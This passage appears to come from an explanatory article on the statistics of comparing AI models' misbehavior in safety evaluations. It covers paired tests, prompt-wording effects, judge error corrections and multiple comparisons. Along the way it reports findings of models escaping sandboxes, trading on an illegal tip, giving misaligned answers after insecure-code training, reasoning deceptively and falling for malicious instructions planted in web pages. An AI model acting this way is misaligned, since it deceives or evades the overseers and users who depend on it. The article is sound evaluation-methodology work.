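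Readers can pair the results only if the developer publishes the outcome of each scenario for both models, or at least the number of scenarios in which both misbehaved. With totals of 60 and 48, the models could have failed together in anywhere from 0 to 48 scenarios, so McNemar's p-value could be anywhere from 0.29 to 0.0005. Sometimes the totals alone rule out significance. Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 differed by about four sandbox escapes in 1,800 scenarios. Even if Opus 5.5 had escaped in every scenario where Mythos 5.2 did and in four more, the p-value would be 0.125.

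## Prompt wording and the choice of scenarios

When both models run the same scenarios, neither gets an easier set. But the developer also has to word each scenario, and a phrase that triggers misbehavior in one model may not affect the other. Running the same prompts more times doesn't remove this problem, so the developer has to decide what the tested prompts represent.

### Fixed and random prompts

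When a claim concerns only the exact prompts tested, such as whether ten patched attacks still work, statisticians treat the prompts as fixed effects. Most safety claims are broader, because almost no users will type the developer's prompts. The prompts are then treated as random effects, meaning a sample from a larger population, and the interval must be wider, as it must when scenarios are a sample.

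Wordings can be treated as a sample only if they are interchangeable. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires rewordings to keep the same task, content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. It treats temperature and the scoring method as fixed choices and recommends reporting how much the result depends on them, because averaging over more prompts doesn't reduce their influence.

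### The model-by-wording interaction

A logistic mixed model shows which effects of wording matter in a comparison. It works with log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value, whereas a probability p has to stay between 0 and 1:

log(p / (1 − p)) = model + scenario + wording + (model × wording)

The first term is each model's general tendency to misbehave. The scenario and wording terms raise or lower the log odds for both models equally. The last term, the interaction, is the extra effect a wording has on one particular model. The model term is fixed because the developer cares about these two models in particular. The other three terms are random draws, and the software estimates their spread from the data.

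If both models run the same scenario in the same words, subtracting one model's log odds from the other's cancels the scenario and wording terms, leaving only the interaction and the difference between the models. The cancellation is only approximate in percentage points. Halving the odds turns 50% into 33% but 2% into 1%, so a wording that raises both models' misbehavior rates also widens the gap between them.

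Suppose a developer tests an older and a newer model on one scenario in five wordings, running each model 2,000 times per wording, and both models misbehave in around 10% of runs. The newer model's rate is lower by 6, 1, −2, 4 and −1 percentage points, where a minus sign means it was higher. The average improvement is 1.6 points. If the claim is only about these five wordings, the 20,000 runs give a 95% interval of about 0.8 to 2.4 points, which looks like a clear improvement.

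When the question is about wordings in general, the five differences are the data. Their standard deviation is 3.4 points, and dividing by √5 gives a standard error of 1.5. The multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78 instead of 1.96 because a standard deviation estimated from only five values is itself uncertain. The interval runs from about −2.6 to 5.8 points, so the newer model could be worse.

Further runs of the same five wordings would hardly narrow the interval. The earlier formula for paired scenarios applies here with wordings in place of scenarios, so the interaction adds less uncertainty only when there are more wordings. In the example, even unlimited runs would leave an interval of about −2.4 to 5.6 points. If the true improvement is 1.6 points, the developer needs about 37 wordings for 80% power.

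A long list of separately written scenarios largely avoids this problem. Anthropic's 1,600 scenarios for Opus 5 each have their own wording, so a standard error calculated across scenarios already includes most of the interaction. The problem returns when all scenarios share some text, such as a system prompt, a tool description or a required answer format, because that text is only one sample of possible wordings, however many scenarios contain it.

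### Measured sensitivity to wording

The classic evidence on prompt format comes from tests of ability. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, gave models of that time 53 classification tasks in formats that differed only in details such as capital letters, separators and spacing. With ten formats per task, the median accuracy gap between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points, and the largest gap in the study was 76 points. If one of two Llama 2 models led by at least 2 points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the other would lead by at least 2 points in a different format. In 76% of these reversals, both results were statistically significant, because the significance tests did not account for variation between formats. *SafetyRepro* reports that test settings, including prompt templates, can also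 reverse comparisons on alignment benchmarks.

The effect on misbehavior can be much larger. In *Minor wording changes produce major shifts in AI behavior*, the research group Aithos used a published scenario in which a model trades shares for a struggling company and receives an illegal tip. The group wrote 36 versions that kept the dilemma but changed names, phrasing or punctuation, and ran each 300 times on seven models at a temperature of 0.7. Llama 3.3 traded on the tip in 43% of runs when the company was called Meridian Partners and in 88% when it was called Phoenix Asset Management. The rates were 53% and 77% with two other names.

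With 300 runs per name, chance explains only a few percentage points of this spread. The 1,200 runs together give a 95% confidence interval for the average rate of 63% to 68% for these four names, but about 32% to 99% for company names in general.

The GPT and Claude models in the experiment each refused to trade on the tip in all of about 10,800 runs. If the runs were independent, the upper bound on each model's rate of trading on the tip would be 0.03%. But the runs cover only 36 wordings, so by the rule of three, up to 8% of similar wordings could still lead a model to trade on it.

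Aithos also found that the four models that broke the law did so more often with the published wording than on average across the variants. This suggests that the original phrasing contained subtle hints or that the published scenario was in the models' training data. Either way, a model's behavior on a published prompt is a poor guide to its behavior in the situation the prompt describes. A published prompt can also bias a comparison between model generations, since the newer model is more likely to have been trained on it. A follow-up, *Published safety prompts may create evaluation blind spots*, recommends families of unpublished prompts instead of single well-known ones.

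System prompts can change the gap between two models without reversing it. *Mind the GAP* (2026) measured how often six models used tools safely. With a system prompt that stressed safety, the Claude model was safe 95% of the time and GPT-5.2 73%. With one that encouraged tool use, the figures were 74% and 16%, so the gap grew from 22 to 58 points. These prompts differ in meaning, so a developer should report them as separate conditions instead of averaging over them. The paper also compared users who made an explicit request with users who only described a goal. This difference had a significant effect only on GPT-5.2, with a p-value of 0.018. If it had no effect on any of the six models, at least one p-value that low would still occur about 10% of the time.

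Other studies found weaker or less consistent effects. *In other words*, a five-day project from mid-2026, tried 26 variations of prompts from three alignment tests on 14 models. Most effects differed in direction between models and tests, although rewording seemed to change sycophancy more than chance would explain. The project used only two or three base prompts per test and ran each variation four times. For a model that misbehaves about half the time, a variation applied to two base prompts would have to change the rate by nearly 40 percentage points to be statistically significant, so these results can't rule out large effects.

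*Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) found that prompts and their interactions with models accounted for little of the variance compared with other sources. It compared three prompting strategies, treating them as a sample from all those in common use. Three is a very small sample for estimating a variance. In the simplest case, the upper end of the 95% interval is almost 40 times the estimate.

Newer models may be less sensitive to prompt wording. Anthropic reports in its card for Opus 4.8 that this model and Mythos Preview behave more consistently than less capable Claude models when the same situation is prompted differently. But when an older model is compared with a newer one, the interaction between model and prompt depends on the sensitivity of both, so an inconsistent older model makes the difference uncertain even if the newer one never varies.

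The choice of benchmark can matter even more than the wording. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested five models on four safety benchmarks with four scaffolds (the software around a model that organizes its work). The interaction between model and benchmark made up about 59% of the random variance, so which model looked safer depended heavily on the benchmark. The paper also estimated that 25% of the variance in the models' average scores reflected stable differences between them, with an interval from 0% to 88%. It concludes that such data can't support using a single safety index in deployment decisions.

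### Cues that affect only one model

The effect of a prompt's wording can depend on what the model learned in training. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained GPT-4o to write insecure code. The trained model gave harmful or hostile answers to 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original model. Asking for the answers as Python strings, a format that resembled the training examples, raised the rate further and exposed misalignment in some models that had appeared aligned on the original questions.

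Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They asked each of eight questions 100 times. Without a system prompt, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the training data. With a system prompt that asked for a Python string, 22.3% of answers were misaligned when insecure code made up 20% of the data, and 25.0% when it made up 90%.

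They also trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the person was bored on a fishing trip. For a question about making a quick buck, the rate rose from 0% to 4.3% when the question mentioned the maritime industry.

A developer who compared these models with the original GPT-4o on the standard questions would find almost no difference. Testing dozens of paraphrases wouldn't help, because paraphrases of a question about a road trip don't mention fishing. A random-effects interval applies only to wordings like those in the sample. Developers therefore need to test conditions in which a new model's training might matter, such as requests for code, and report the results for each separately.

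Dubiński and colleagues deliberately included harmful training data, so their rates don't estimate how often released models behave this way. But successive model generations differ in their training data, so some cues could plausibly affect one generation and not the other.

Averages can hide differences between questions, even in a small set. As the share of insecure code increased, the average rate with the Python prompt rose steadily, but the rate on some questions peaked and then fell. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* tested versions of a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 48 questions, each run 15 times. In one set of experiments, misaligned answers were especially common on questions about medical advice, illegal recommendations and vulnerable users.

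### How much scenarios can differ

*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) gives a rare estimate of how much test items differ on the log-odds scale. The preregistered study tested five open-weight models on 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version without a key detail. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The study measured factual errors, so its figures only suggest what to expect for misbehavior.

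Question difficulty had a standard deviation of 2.8 on the log-odds scale, so the odds of an error are about 16 times as high on a question one standard deviation harder. If a model gets a typical question wrong 20% of the time, it will fail 80% of the time on a question one standard deviation harder and 1.5% of the time on a question one standard deviation easier.

When questions differ this much in difficulty, the odds ratio depends on whether one compares versions of the same question or pools all the questions. When the detail was missing, the error rate among attempted answers rose from 39.1% to 52.0%, an odds ratio of 1.69. The mixed model, which compares the two versions of the same question, gives 4.12, with an interval from 2.76 to 6.14. The pooled ratio is smaller partly because many questions are so easy or so hard that the missing detail hardly changes their error rate. A standard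 approximation of this effect reduces 4.12 to about 2.1. The remaining difference between 2.1 and 1.69 may arise because the models declined to answer a third of the incomplete questions, possibly the harder ones.

Matched pairs support the larger figure. A model was right only with the complete question in 97 pairs and only with the incomplete question in 20, a ratio of 4.9.

A newer model may have a quarter of the older model's odds of misbehaving in each scenario, but half its odds when the scenarios are pooled. Both figures are correct, but the pooled one depends on the developer's mix of scenarios.

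If misbehavior varied this much between scenarios and a typical scenario had a rate of 0.1%, the average rate would be about 2%. The most provocative 5% of scenarios would then produce about 70% of the incidents. A developer could change the measured rate a lot by including a few more or fewer of them.

### Scenarios chosen because a model failed

Developers often collect scenarios in which an existing model went wrong, which can make its successor look safer than it is. Suppose two models each misbehave in half their runs of 2% of scenarios and never in the rest, and the two sets of scenarios don't overlap. Both have an overall rate of 1%. On a list of the older model's failures, the older model will misbehave in about half its runs and the newer one in none. Running the list again doesn't remove this bias, because the older model's weaknesses are real and the list leaves out the newer model's.

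Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 includes a comparison that may favor the newer model because the attacks were developed against Opus 4.7. Professional testers searched for malicious instructions that would mislead Opus 4.7 when planted in web pages. Anthropic then tried the attacks on several models in 129 web environments, ten times in each. With extended thinking and no added safeguards, at least one attempt succeeded in 78.3% of environments for Opus 4.7 and 62.8% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic warns that the attacks may miss weaknesses specific to Opus 4.8, so part of the improvement could come from using attacks designed for Opus 4.7. The attacks do carry over to other models, succeeding at least once in 76.0% of environments for Sonnet 4.6.

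Anthropic's audit has a similar weakness on a smaller scale. Some of its scenarios continue real sessions that led to reckless actions, and Anthropic names these as the most likely source of bias in its results. The set of scenarios would be fairer if auditors searched equally hard for failures in both models, or wrote the scenarios without looking at either model's results.

### Investigators that adapt to the model

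An investigator that presses harder when a model wavers resembles a determined user more closely than a fixed prompt does. But adapting to each model weakens the pairing and adds the investigator as a source of variance. One investigator might be good at talking the older model into fraud but bad at persuading the newer one, while another has the opposite strengths. The variance from this model-by-investigator interaction shrinks only with more investigators, not with more scenarios per investigator.

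For Opus 4.8, Anthropic used two models as investigators: Mythos Preview and a version of Opus 4.7 trained to be helpful without the usual refusals. Each investigator explored about 1,300 scenarios with every tested model, giving 2,600 investigations per model, and Anthropic averaged the scores from both. Anthropic states that the two investigators "generally agree" and that switching investigators would never have turned a significant result in favor of one model into "a significant result disfavoring that model".

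That standard is easy to meet. Two investigators would fail it only if they found significant results in opposite directions. They could meet it even if one found a large improvement and the other found none, or if one found an improvement five times as large as the other's.

Such reversals are rare even when the investigators provide no useful information. If two models are equally safe on some behavior, each investigator has a 2.5% chance of a significant result in each direction. The chance that two investigators get significant results in opposite directions is 2 × 0.025 × 0.025, or 1 in 800. Across 40 independent behaviors, there would be no reversal 95% of the time.

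Real disagreement between the investigators could also go unnoticed. Suppose the newer model is truly better by two standard errors with one investigator and worse by the same amount with the other. Each result would be significant in the true direction about 52% of the time, so both would be significant, and reveal the reversal, only about 27% of the time. Anthropic's statement makes it unlikely that the investigators strongly contradict each other on many behaviors, but it is weak evidence about any single behavior.

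Anthropic could test the agreement directly by calculating the difference between the two models separately for each investigator and subtracting one difference from the other. If the two sets of investigations are independent and equally precise, the result has twice the standard error of the averaged difference. Modest disagreements would remain hard to detect, but a confidence interval would show how large they could be.

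Two investigators are also too few to support a claim about investigators in general. If one finds an improvement of 0.1 points on the 10-point scale and the other finds 0.2, the average is 0.15, but the 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.8, because with only two values the standard error is multiplied by 12.7. The intervals in a system card are therefore best read as applying only to the investigators Anthropic used.

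Those investigators are also both Anthropic models, and one of them, Mythos Preview, was among the models being compared. If they share a blind spot, they will agree and both be wrong. An investigator from another developer would be a stronger check, as long as it tested both generations. Anthropic changed its investigators between the Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 audits, which is another reason not to compare scores from the two cards directly.

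## Mistakes by the judge that labels misbehavior

The calculations so far have assumed that the judge's verdicts are correct. But when misbehavior is rare, even a judge that is right 98% of the time can raise more false alarms than true ones. Its mistakes can shrink or reverse a real difference between two models, or create a difference where none exists.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the observed rate

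A judge's sensitivity is the probability that it flags a run in which the model misbehaved. Its specificity is the probability that it passes a run in which the model behaved well. The share of runs that it flags is therefore

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose an older model misbehaves in 1% of runs and a newer one in 0.5%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. In 10,000 runs of the older model, the judge flags 90 of the 100 runs with misbehavior and 198 of the 9,900 clean ones, so the observed rate is 2.9%. In 10,000 runs of the newer model, it flags 45 of the 50 runs with misbehavior and 199 of the 9,950 clean ones, so the observed rate is 2.4%. The observed rate is only about 15% lower for the newer model, even though the true rate is half as high.

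More runs narrow the confidence interval but leave it centered on the wrong rate. With 10,000 runs, the 95% interval for the older model is about 2.6% to 3.2%, and with a million it is 2.85% to 2.91%. Neither interval contains the true rate of 1%. The judge's false alarms also make the improvement harder to detect. A developer needs about 21,000 runs per model to detect it with 80% power, compared with 4,700 if the judge were perfect.

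Specificity matters most for rare behaviors because nearly all runs are clean. OpenAI estimates in its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking that 99.9534% of the model's outputs will not violate its harassment policy, so about 0.047% will. A judge with a specificity of 99.95% would flag about 0.05% of outputs even if none violated the policy.

Low sensitivity mainly weakens results in which the judge finds no incidents. If the judge catches only half of all incidents, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 6/n on the misbehavior rate instead of 3/n. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026) calculates that ruling out a 5% rate takes about 75 clean transcripts if human graders catch 80% of incidents, and about 120 if an AI grader catches 50%.

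### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Solving the formula for the true rate gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the older model this is (2.88% − 2%) / 0.88, or 1%. The denominator, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose flags are unrelated to misbehavior.

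The developer has to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from runs that people have labeled, which adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include it in the variance of the corrected rate:

variance = [r(1 − r)/n + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / J²

Here r is the observed rate in n judged runs, p is the corrected rate, Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of clean and misbehaving runs that people labeled. With 10,000 judged runs, 500 labeled clean runs and 50 labeled misbehaving runs, the older model's interval is 0% to 2.4%. If the developer knew the judge's error rates exactly, the interval would be 0.6% to 1.4%. Nearly all of the extra width comes from uncertainty about the specificity.

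Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, using 1,000 judged items and 200 human labels. Their corrected intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while uncorrected intervals almost never did, except at a few true rates. They simulated rates from 0 to 100% in five-point steps, so the simulation provides little evidence about rates like 0.5%.

When misbehavior is rare, it can be better to ignore the judge and count only the human labels. Lee and colleagues derive the conditions under which the corrected estimate has lower variance than an estimate from the same number of human labels alone. By their formula, if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 99.0% when the true rate is 1%, and 99.9% when it is 0.1%. Roughly, the judge's error rate must be lower than the model's misbehavior rate.

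### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine many automatic labels with a few human ones in a different way. They use the human labels to measure the judge's average error directly, without estimating its sensitivity and specificity:

estimate = judge's rate on all runs + average of (human label − judge's label) on the checked runs

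Suppose the judge flags 2.9% of a large set of runs. People check a random sample of 1,000 and find misbehavior in 10, while the judge flagged 29 of the same 1,000. The judge's rate is 1.9 points too high in the sample, so subtracting 1.9 points from the rate in the full set gives an estimate of 1.0%. The method gives valid confidence intervals without any assumptions about how the judge works. A developer could also use it to estimate averages, such as the mean severity score in an audit.

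An inaccurate judge can still make the estimate less precise. In this example, the standard error is about 0.45 points even with unlimited judged runs, compared with 0.31 for the 1,000 human labels alone. A later version of the method therefore multiplies the judge's labels by a weight, λ, in both parts of the formula. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate remains unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the judge is biased, and that a suitable λ keeps the variance no higher than with human labels alone.

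Here the best λ is about 0.3, which lowers the standard error to 0.27. With the judge, 1,000 human labels give about the same precision as 1,400 without it. If the judge's specificity were 99.9% instead of 98%, they would give the precision of about 5,200. For rare misbehavior, a developer may therefore gain more from reducing the judge's false alarms than from making more runs.

The checked runs must be representative of the runs that the developer wants to measure. Lee and colleagues show that this method is biased if the two sets have different true misbehavior rates, while the Rogan-Gladen correction still works if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. A developer can therefore be tempted to label the older model's runs once and reuse the judge's error rates for every later model.

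### Which runs people should check

A random sample contains few cases of a rare behavior. If a model misbehaves in 0.1% of runs, 200 random runs have an 82% chance of containing no misbehavior, so they usually can't show whether the judge would catch it. Mohl and colleagues estimate that measuring the judge's sensitivity usefully requires about 100 confirmed cases. Finding that many in a random sample means checking about 1,000 runs if the rate is 10%, but about 100,000 if it is 0.1%.

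People can get a more precise estimate from the same number of checks by checking flagged and unflagged runs at different rates, then weighting each checked run by the number of runs it represents. In the earlier example, the judge flags 288 of the older model's 10,000 runs. If people check all 288 and 712 of the 9,712 unflagged runs, each flagged run counts once and each checked unflagged run counts 13.6 times. The standard error of the misbehavior rate is then about 0.15 points, compared with 0.31 for 1,000 random checks. Matching that precision would take about 4,400 random checks.

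The judge's sensitivity remains hard to measure. The judge missed about 10 of the older model's incidents, and a sample of 712 unflagged runs will contain none of them about half the time. If it contains none, the developer would estimate the sensitivity at 100%, although the sample would be compatible with up to about 40 missed incidents.

Mohl and colleagues used this kind of sampling to test AI scanners that look for flaws in benchmarks, such as leaked answers or broken tools. They aimed to check 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark. For leaked answers, people checked 333 of 1,081 transcripts, and the GPT-5.4 scanner's estimated sensitivity was 70%, with an interval of 58% to 84%. For broken tools, the estimate was 74%, with a wider interval of 42% to 100%. The reviewers could see the scanners' outputs while grading, which may have increased their agreement with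 the scanners.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) uses a continuous risk score to set each item's chance of being sampled. It never uses the score as a label, so an inaccurate score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it if the weights are right.

 The labels in that paper come from a language model, whose behavior can drift, so it recommends checking them continually against human judgment.

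### How well judges agree with people

Studies often report a judge's reliability as Cohen's kappa, which adjusts agreement for chance:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa depends on how common misbehavior is. If half of runs involve misbehavior, the judge in the earlier example agrees with the truth 94% of the time and has a kappa of 0.88. If only 1% do, the same judge agrees 98% of the time, but its kappa is 0.46. A judge that never flags anything would agree 99% of the time in that second case and have a kappa of 0. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement beside kappa for this reason.

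Several recent studies compared judges' safety labels with people's. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) covers replies to users showing signs of psychosis, and *MHSafeEval* (2026) covers replies by AI counselors. *IndicSafe* (2026) covers safety in South Asian languages, *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) covers difficult edge cases, and *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) examines how tense and language affect safety.

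| Responses judged | Human check | Agreement with judge | Kappa with judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to users with psychosis | Human consensus | Not given | 0.56 to 0.75 for three judges |
| AI counseling | Two experts | 78% to 87% | 0.33 to 0.39 |
| South Asian languages | 5% sample | Not given | 0.56 to 0.71 by category |
| Edge cases | Three researchers, 50 responses | 84% | 0.71 |
| Tense and language | Two experts, 270 responses | 87% | Not given |

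The studies differ in how common harm was and how clearly they defined it, so their figures can't be read as a ranking. Reliability also varies within a study. In the study on psychosis, kappa ranged from 0.34 to 1.00 depending on the judge and the criterion, so a developer who has validated a judge on one behavior can't assume it works on another.

A judge's error rates can also look too low when they are calculated as shares of all responses. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* reports a false positive rate of 3.7% and a false negative rate of 9.6%, both as shares of all 270 responses. Its other figures imply that about 195 responses were harmful and about 75 were harmless, so the judge missed about 13% of the harmful responses and wrongly flagged about 13% of the harmless ones. With those error rates, a model that misbehaved in 1% of runs would appear to misbehave in about 14%.

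None of these checks is large enough to validate a judge for very rare behavior. By the rule of three, showing that specificity is above 99.9% takes about 3,000 clean runs with no false alarms.

### When the judge's errors differ between models

If a judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for both models, the observed difference equals the true difference multiplied by J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1). The observed difference is then too small, but it has the right sign as long as J is positive. If the judge's error rates differ between the models, the observed difference can have the wrong sign. Suppose both models misbehave in 1% of runs, and the judge has 90% sensitivity for both but a specificity of 98% for the older model and 99% for the newer one. The observed rates are 2.9% and 1.9%, so the newer model appears to misbehave a third less often. Even if its true rate were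 1.5%, its observed rate would be 2.3%, still lower than the older model's. With 10,000 runs per model, that difference would have a p-value of about 0.02, in favor of the model that misbehaves more.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data when comparing two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on exam questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, made it appear 12.7 points less accurate, with an interval of 7.9 to 17.3. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's.

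Applying the same Rogan-Gladen correction to both models increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind. Correcting each model separately gave an interval more than 100 points wide. Prediction-powered inference, with separate human labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points and its interval excluded the true value. In mathematics, where the two models were almost equally accurate, the judge's J did not differ significantly between them, yet its raw verdicts showed a significant gap of 4.6 points. A nonsignificant difference in J is therefore not enough to justify using the same correction for both models.

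A judge related to one of the tested models may be biased, but the direction of the bias is hard to predict. Fiedler's other judge, Gemma 4 31B, also underrated Gemma 3 in biology. For the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic had Opus 4.7 score Opus 4.8 on one evaluation, and acknowledged that the scores might reflect the judge's biases. Testing whether a judge favors work labeled as Claude's can reveal favoritism toward the label, but not blind spots that the judge and the tested model share.

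Differences in writing style can have the same effect. In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, the judges tended to reward definitive answers with caveats where people wanted the model to ask for clarification or abstain. A newer model that added more caveats could score better with such a judge without behaving better. In *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) switched off internal features of open models. Strong interventions produced incoherent text, which a safety judge sometimes labeled unsafe. For the smallest model, a second judge agreed with the first barely more often than expected by chance.

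*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges with human labels on responses from four open models. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges' accuracy was often close to that of guessing. For harmful requests sent without an elaborate attack, one judge was right 45% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B's responses and 58% of the time on those of a larger Gemma model. People labeled only responses that another judge had already flagged, which left out most of the easy refusals and any harmful responses that judge missed, so these figures are not typical of all responses. By the paper's counts, people considered 1,437 of the 6,642 labeled responses harmful, although its text reverses the percentages.

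Using several judges only partly solves the problem. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong on some behaviors. Judges can also flag similar numbers of responses but disagree about which ones. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), three safety classifiers flagged 14%, 17% and 20% of responses, but their pairwise kappas were only 0.47 to 0.66, and each was more sensitive to certain kinds of harm. If a newer model's misbehavior shifts from one kind to another, the same judge can catch a different share of it.

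Reading the flagged runs can reveal such problems. OpenAI reports a score of 0.868 for GPT-5.5 on requests involving hate, where higher is better, compared with 0.927 and 0.943 for two other models in the same table. It investigated and found that requests to translate hateful text had caused the low score, and that translating such text doesn't violate its policies.

A developer can also calculate how much the judge's errors would have to differ between two models to explain the difference in their measured rates. According to AEI, an American think tank, OpenAI's GPT-5 system card reports that a monitor flagged deceptive reasoning in 4.8% of responses by o3, an earlier model, and 2.1% by GPT-5-thinking. About 81% of the flags were correct, and the monitor caught 84% of deceptive responses. If these figures hold for both models, the true rates are about 4.6% and 2.0%. If the monitor instead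 caught the same share of deceptive responses from each model, but only its flags on GPT-5-thinking were 81% correct, the models would be equally deceptive if about 35% of its flags on o3 were correct. Such a large gap is possible, but checking a few dozen flagged responses from each model would probably reveal it.

Published error bars can leave out the judge's mistakes. Anthropic's Bloom, a tool that generates tests for a chosen behavior, counts a run as misbehavior if Claude Opus 4.1 scores it at least 7 out of 10. Its error bars show the standard deviation across three repetitions of 100 runs, so they would not widen if the judge made the same mistake every time. Fiedler recommends stating which sources of uncertainty an interval covers, and reporting the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, with intervals. This requires people to label runs from both models, preferably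 without knowing which model produced them.

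## Comparing dozens of behaviors at once

Even with a perfect judge, a system card that compares two models on dozens of behaviors will usually contain some differences that are due to chance. Each test at the 5% level has a one in 20 chance of finding a difference when the models behave alike.

### Counting the comparisons in the Opus 5 audit

Anthropic lists 57 metrics in its automated audit of Opus 5. Twenty cover misuse and general misalignment, 3 cover uncooperative behavior, 8 cover misleading users, 10 cover unwanted actions the model takes on its own initiative, 6 cover the reliability of the assessment, and 10 cover character traits such as warmth. Anthropic compares Opus 5 with Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on each metric, which makes 171 comparisons.

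If all four models behaved identically and every test had a false-alarm rate of exactly 5%, about 8.6 of the 171 comparisons would be significant on average. Roughly half of these would look like improvements and half like regressions. Fisher's test would produce fewer false alarms for very rare behaviors.

Anthropic plots each score with a 95% interval, so a reader who scans the charts for clear gaps is in effect running all 171 tests by eye. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, describe the simple safeguard of stating how many significant results chance alone would produce. Here chance would explain about 9 at most, which is 14% of the significant results if there were 60, but could be most of them if there were only 12.

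### What correlation between metrics changes

The 57 metrics overlap a great deal. The judge scores every transcript on every dimension, so one conversation in which a model helps with fraud can raise its scores for fraud, cooperation with misuse and misaligned behavior in general. The three comparisons on each metric also use the same Opus 5 results, so a lucky set of runs on one behavior would make Opus 5 look better against all three other models.

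Correlation between metrics makes false differences occur in clusters, without changing their average number. Suppose a developer compares a new model with one predecessor on 57 metrics, and nothing has changed. If the metrics are independent, the developer has a 95% chance of finding at least one false difference, and the average number is 2.85. If the metrics instead form ten groups of similar size, and all the metrics in a group rise and fall together, the chance of any false difference drops to 40%. The average is still 2.85, so when false differences occur, there are about seven on average.

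Seven related improvements may be no stronger evidence than one. For the same reason, it is a mistake to count how many of the 57 metrics improved as if each were a separate coin toss.

### Three ways to correct for many tests

Statisticians define the overall risk of error in two main ways. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false finding in the whole set of tests. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false findings among the differences declared significant, with the share counted as zero if no differences are declared significant. A developer who declares 40 differences significant, two of them wrongly, has made at least one false finding, but only 5% of the findings are false.

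The Bonferroni correction limits the family-wise error rate by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With ten tests, a result needs a p-value of 0.005 or less to count as significant. The correction works for any correlation between the tests, because the probability that at least one of several events happens can never exceed the sum of their probabilities. Gelman and colleagues write that it implicitly assumes independent tests, but correlation only makes it stricter than necessary.

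Sture Holm's method from 1979 gives the same guarantee and never finds fewer differences than Bonferroni:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold, and declare only the ones before it significant.

Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg's method, from 1995, limits the false discovery rate instead:

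1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Multiply each p-value's rank by 0.05 and divide by the number of tests to get its threshold.
3. Find the largest p-value that is at or below its threshold, and declare it and all smaller ones significant.

Suppose that a developer compares two models on ten behaviors and gets the p-values below.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
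|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.11 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

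Without any correction, six differences are significant. Bonferroni and Holm both keep two. Holm would also have kept the third if its p-value had been 0.006. Benjamini-Hochberg keeps five, including one whose p-value of 0.021 is above its own threshold, because a larger p-value passes.

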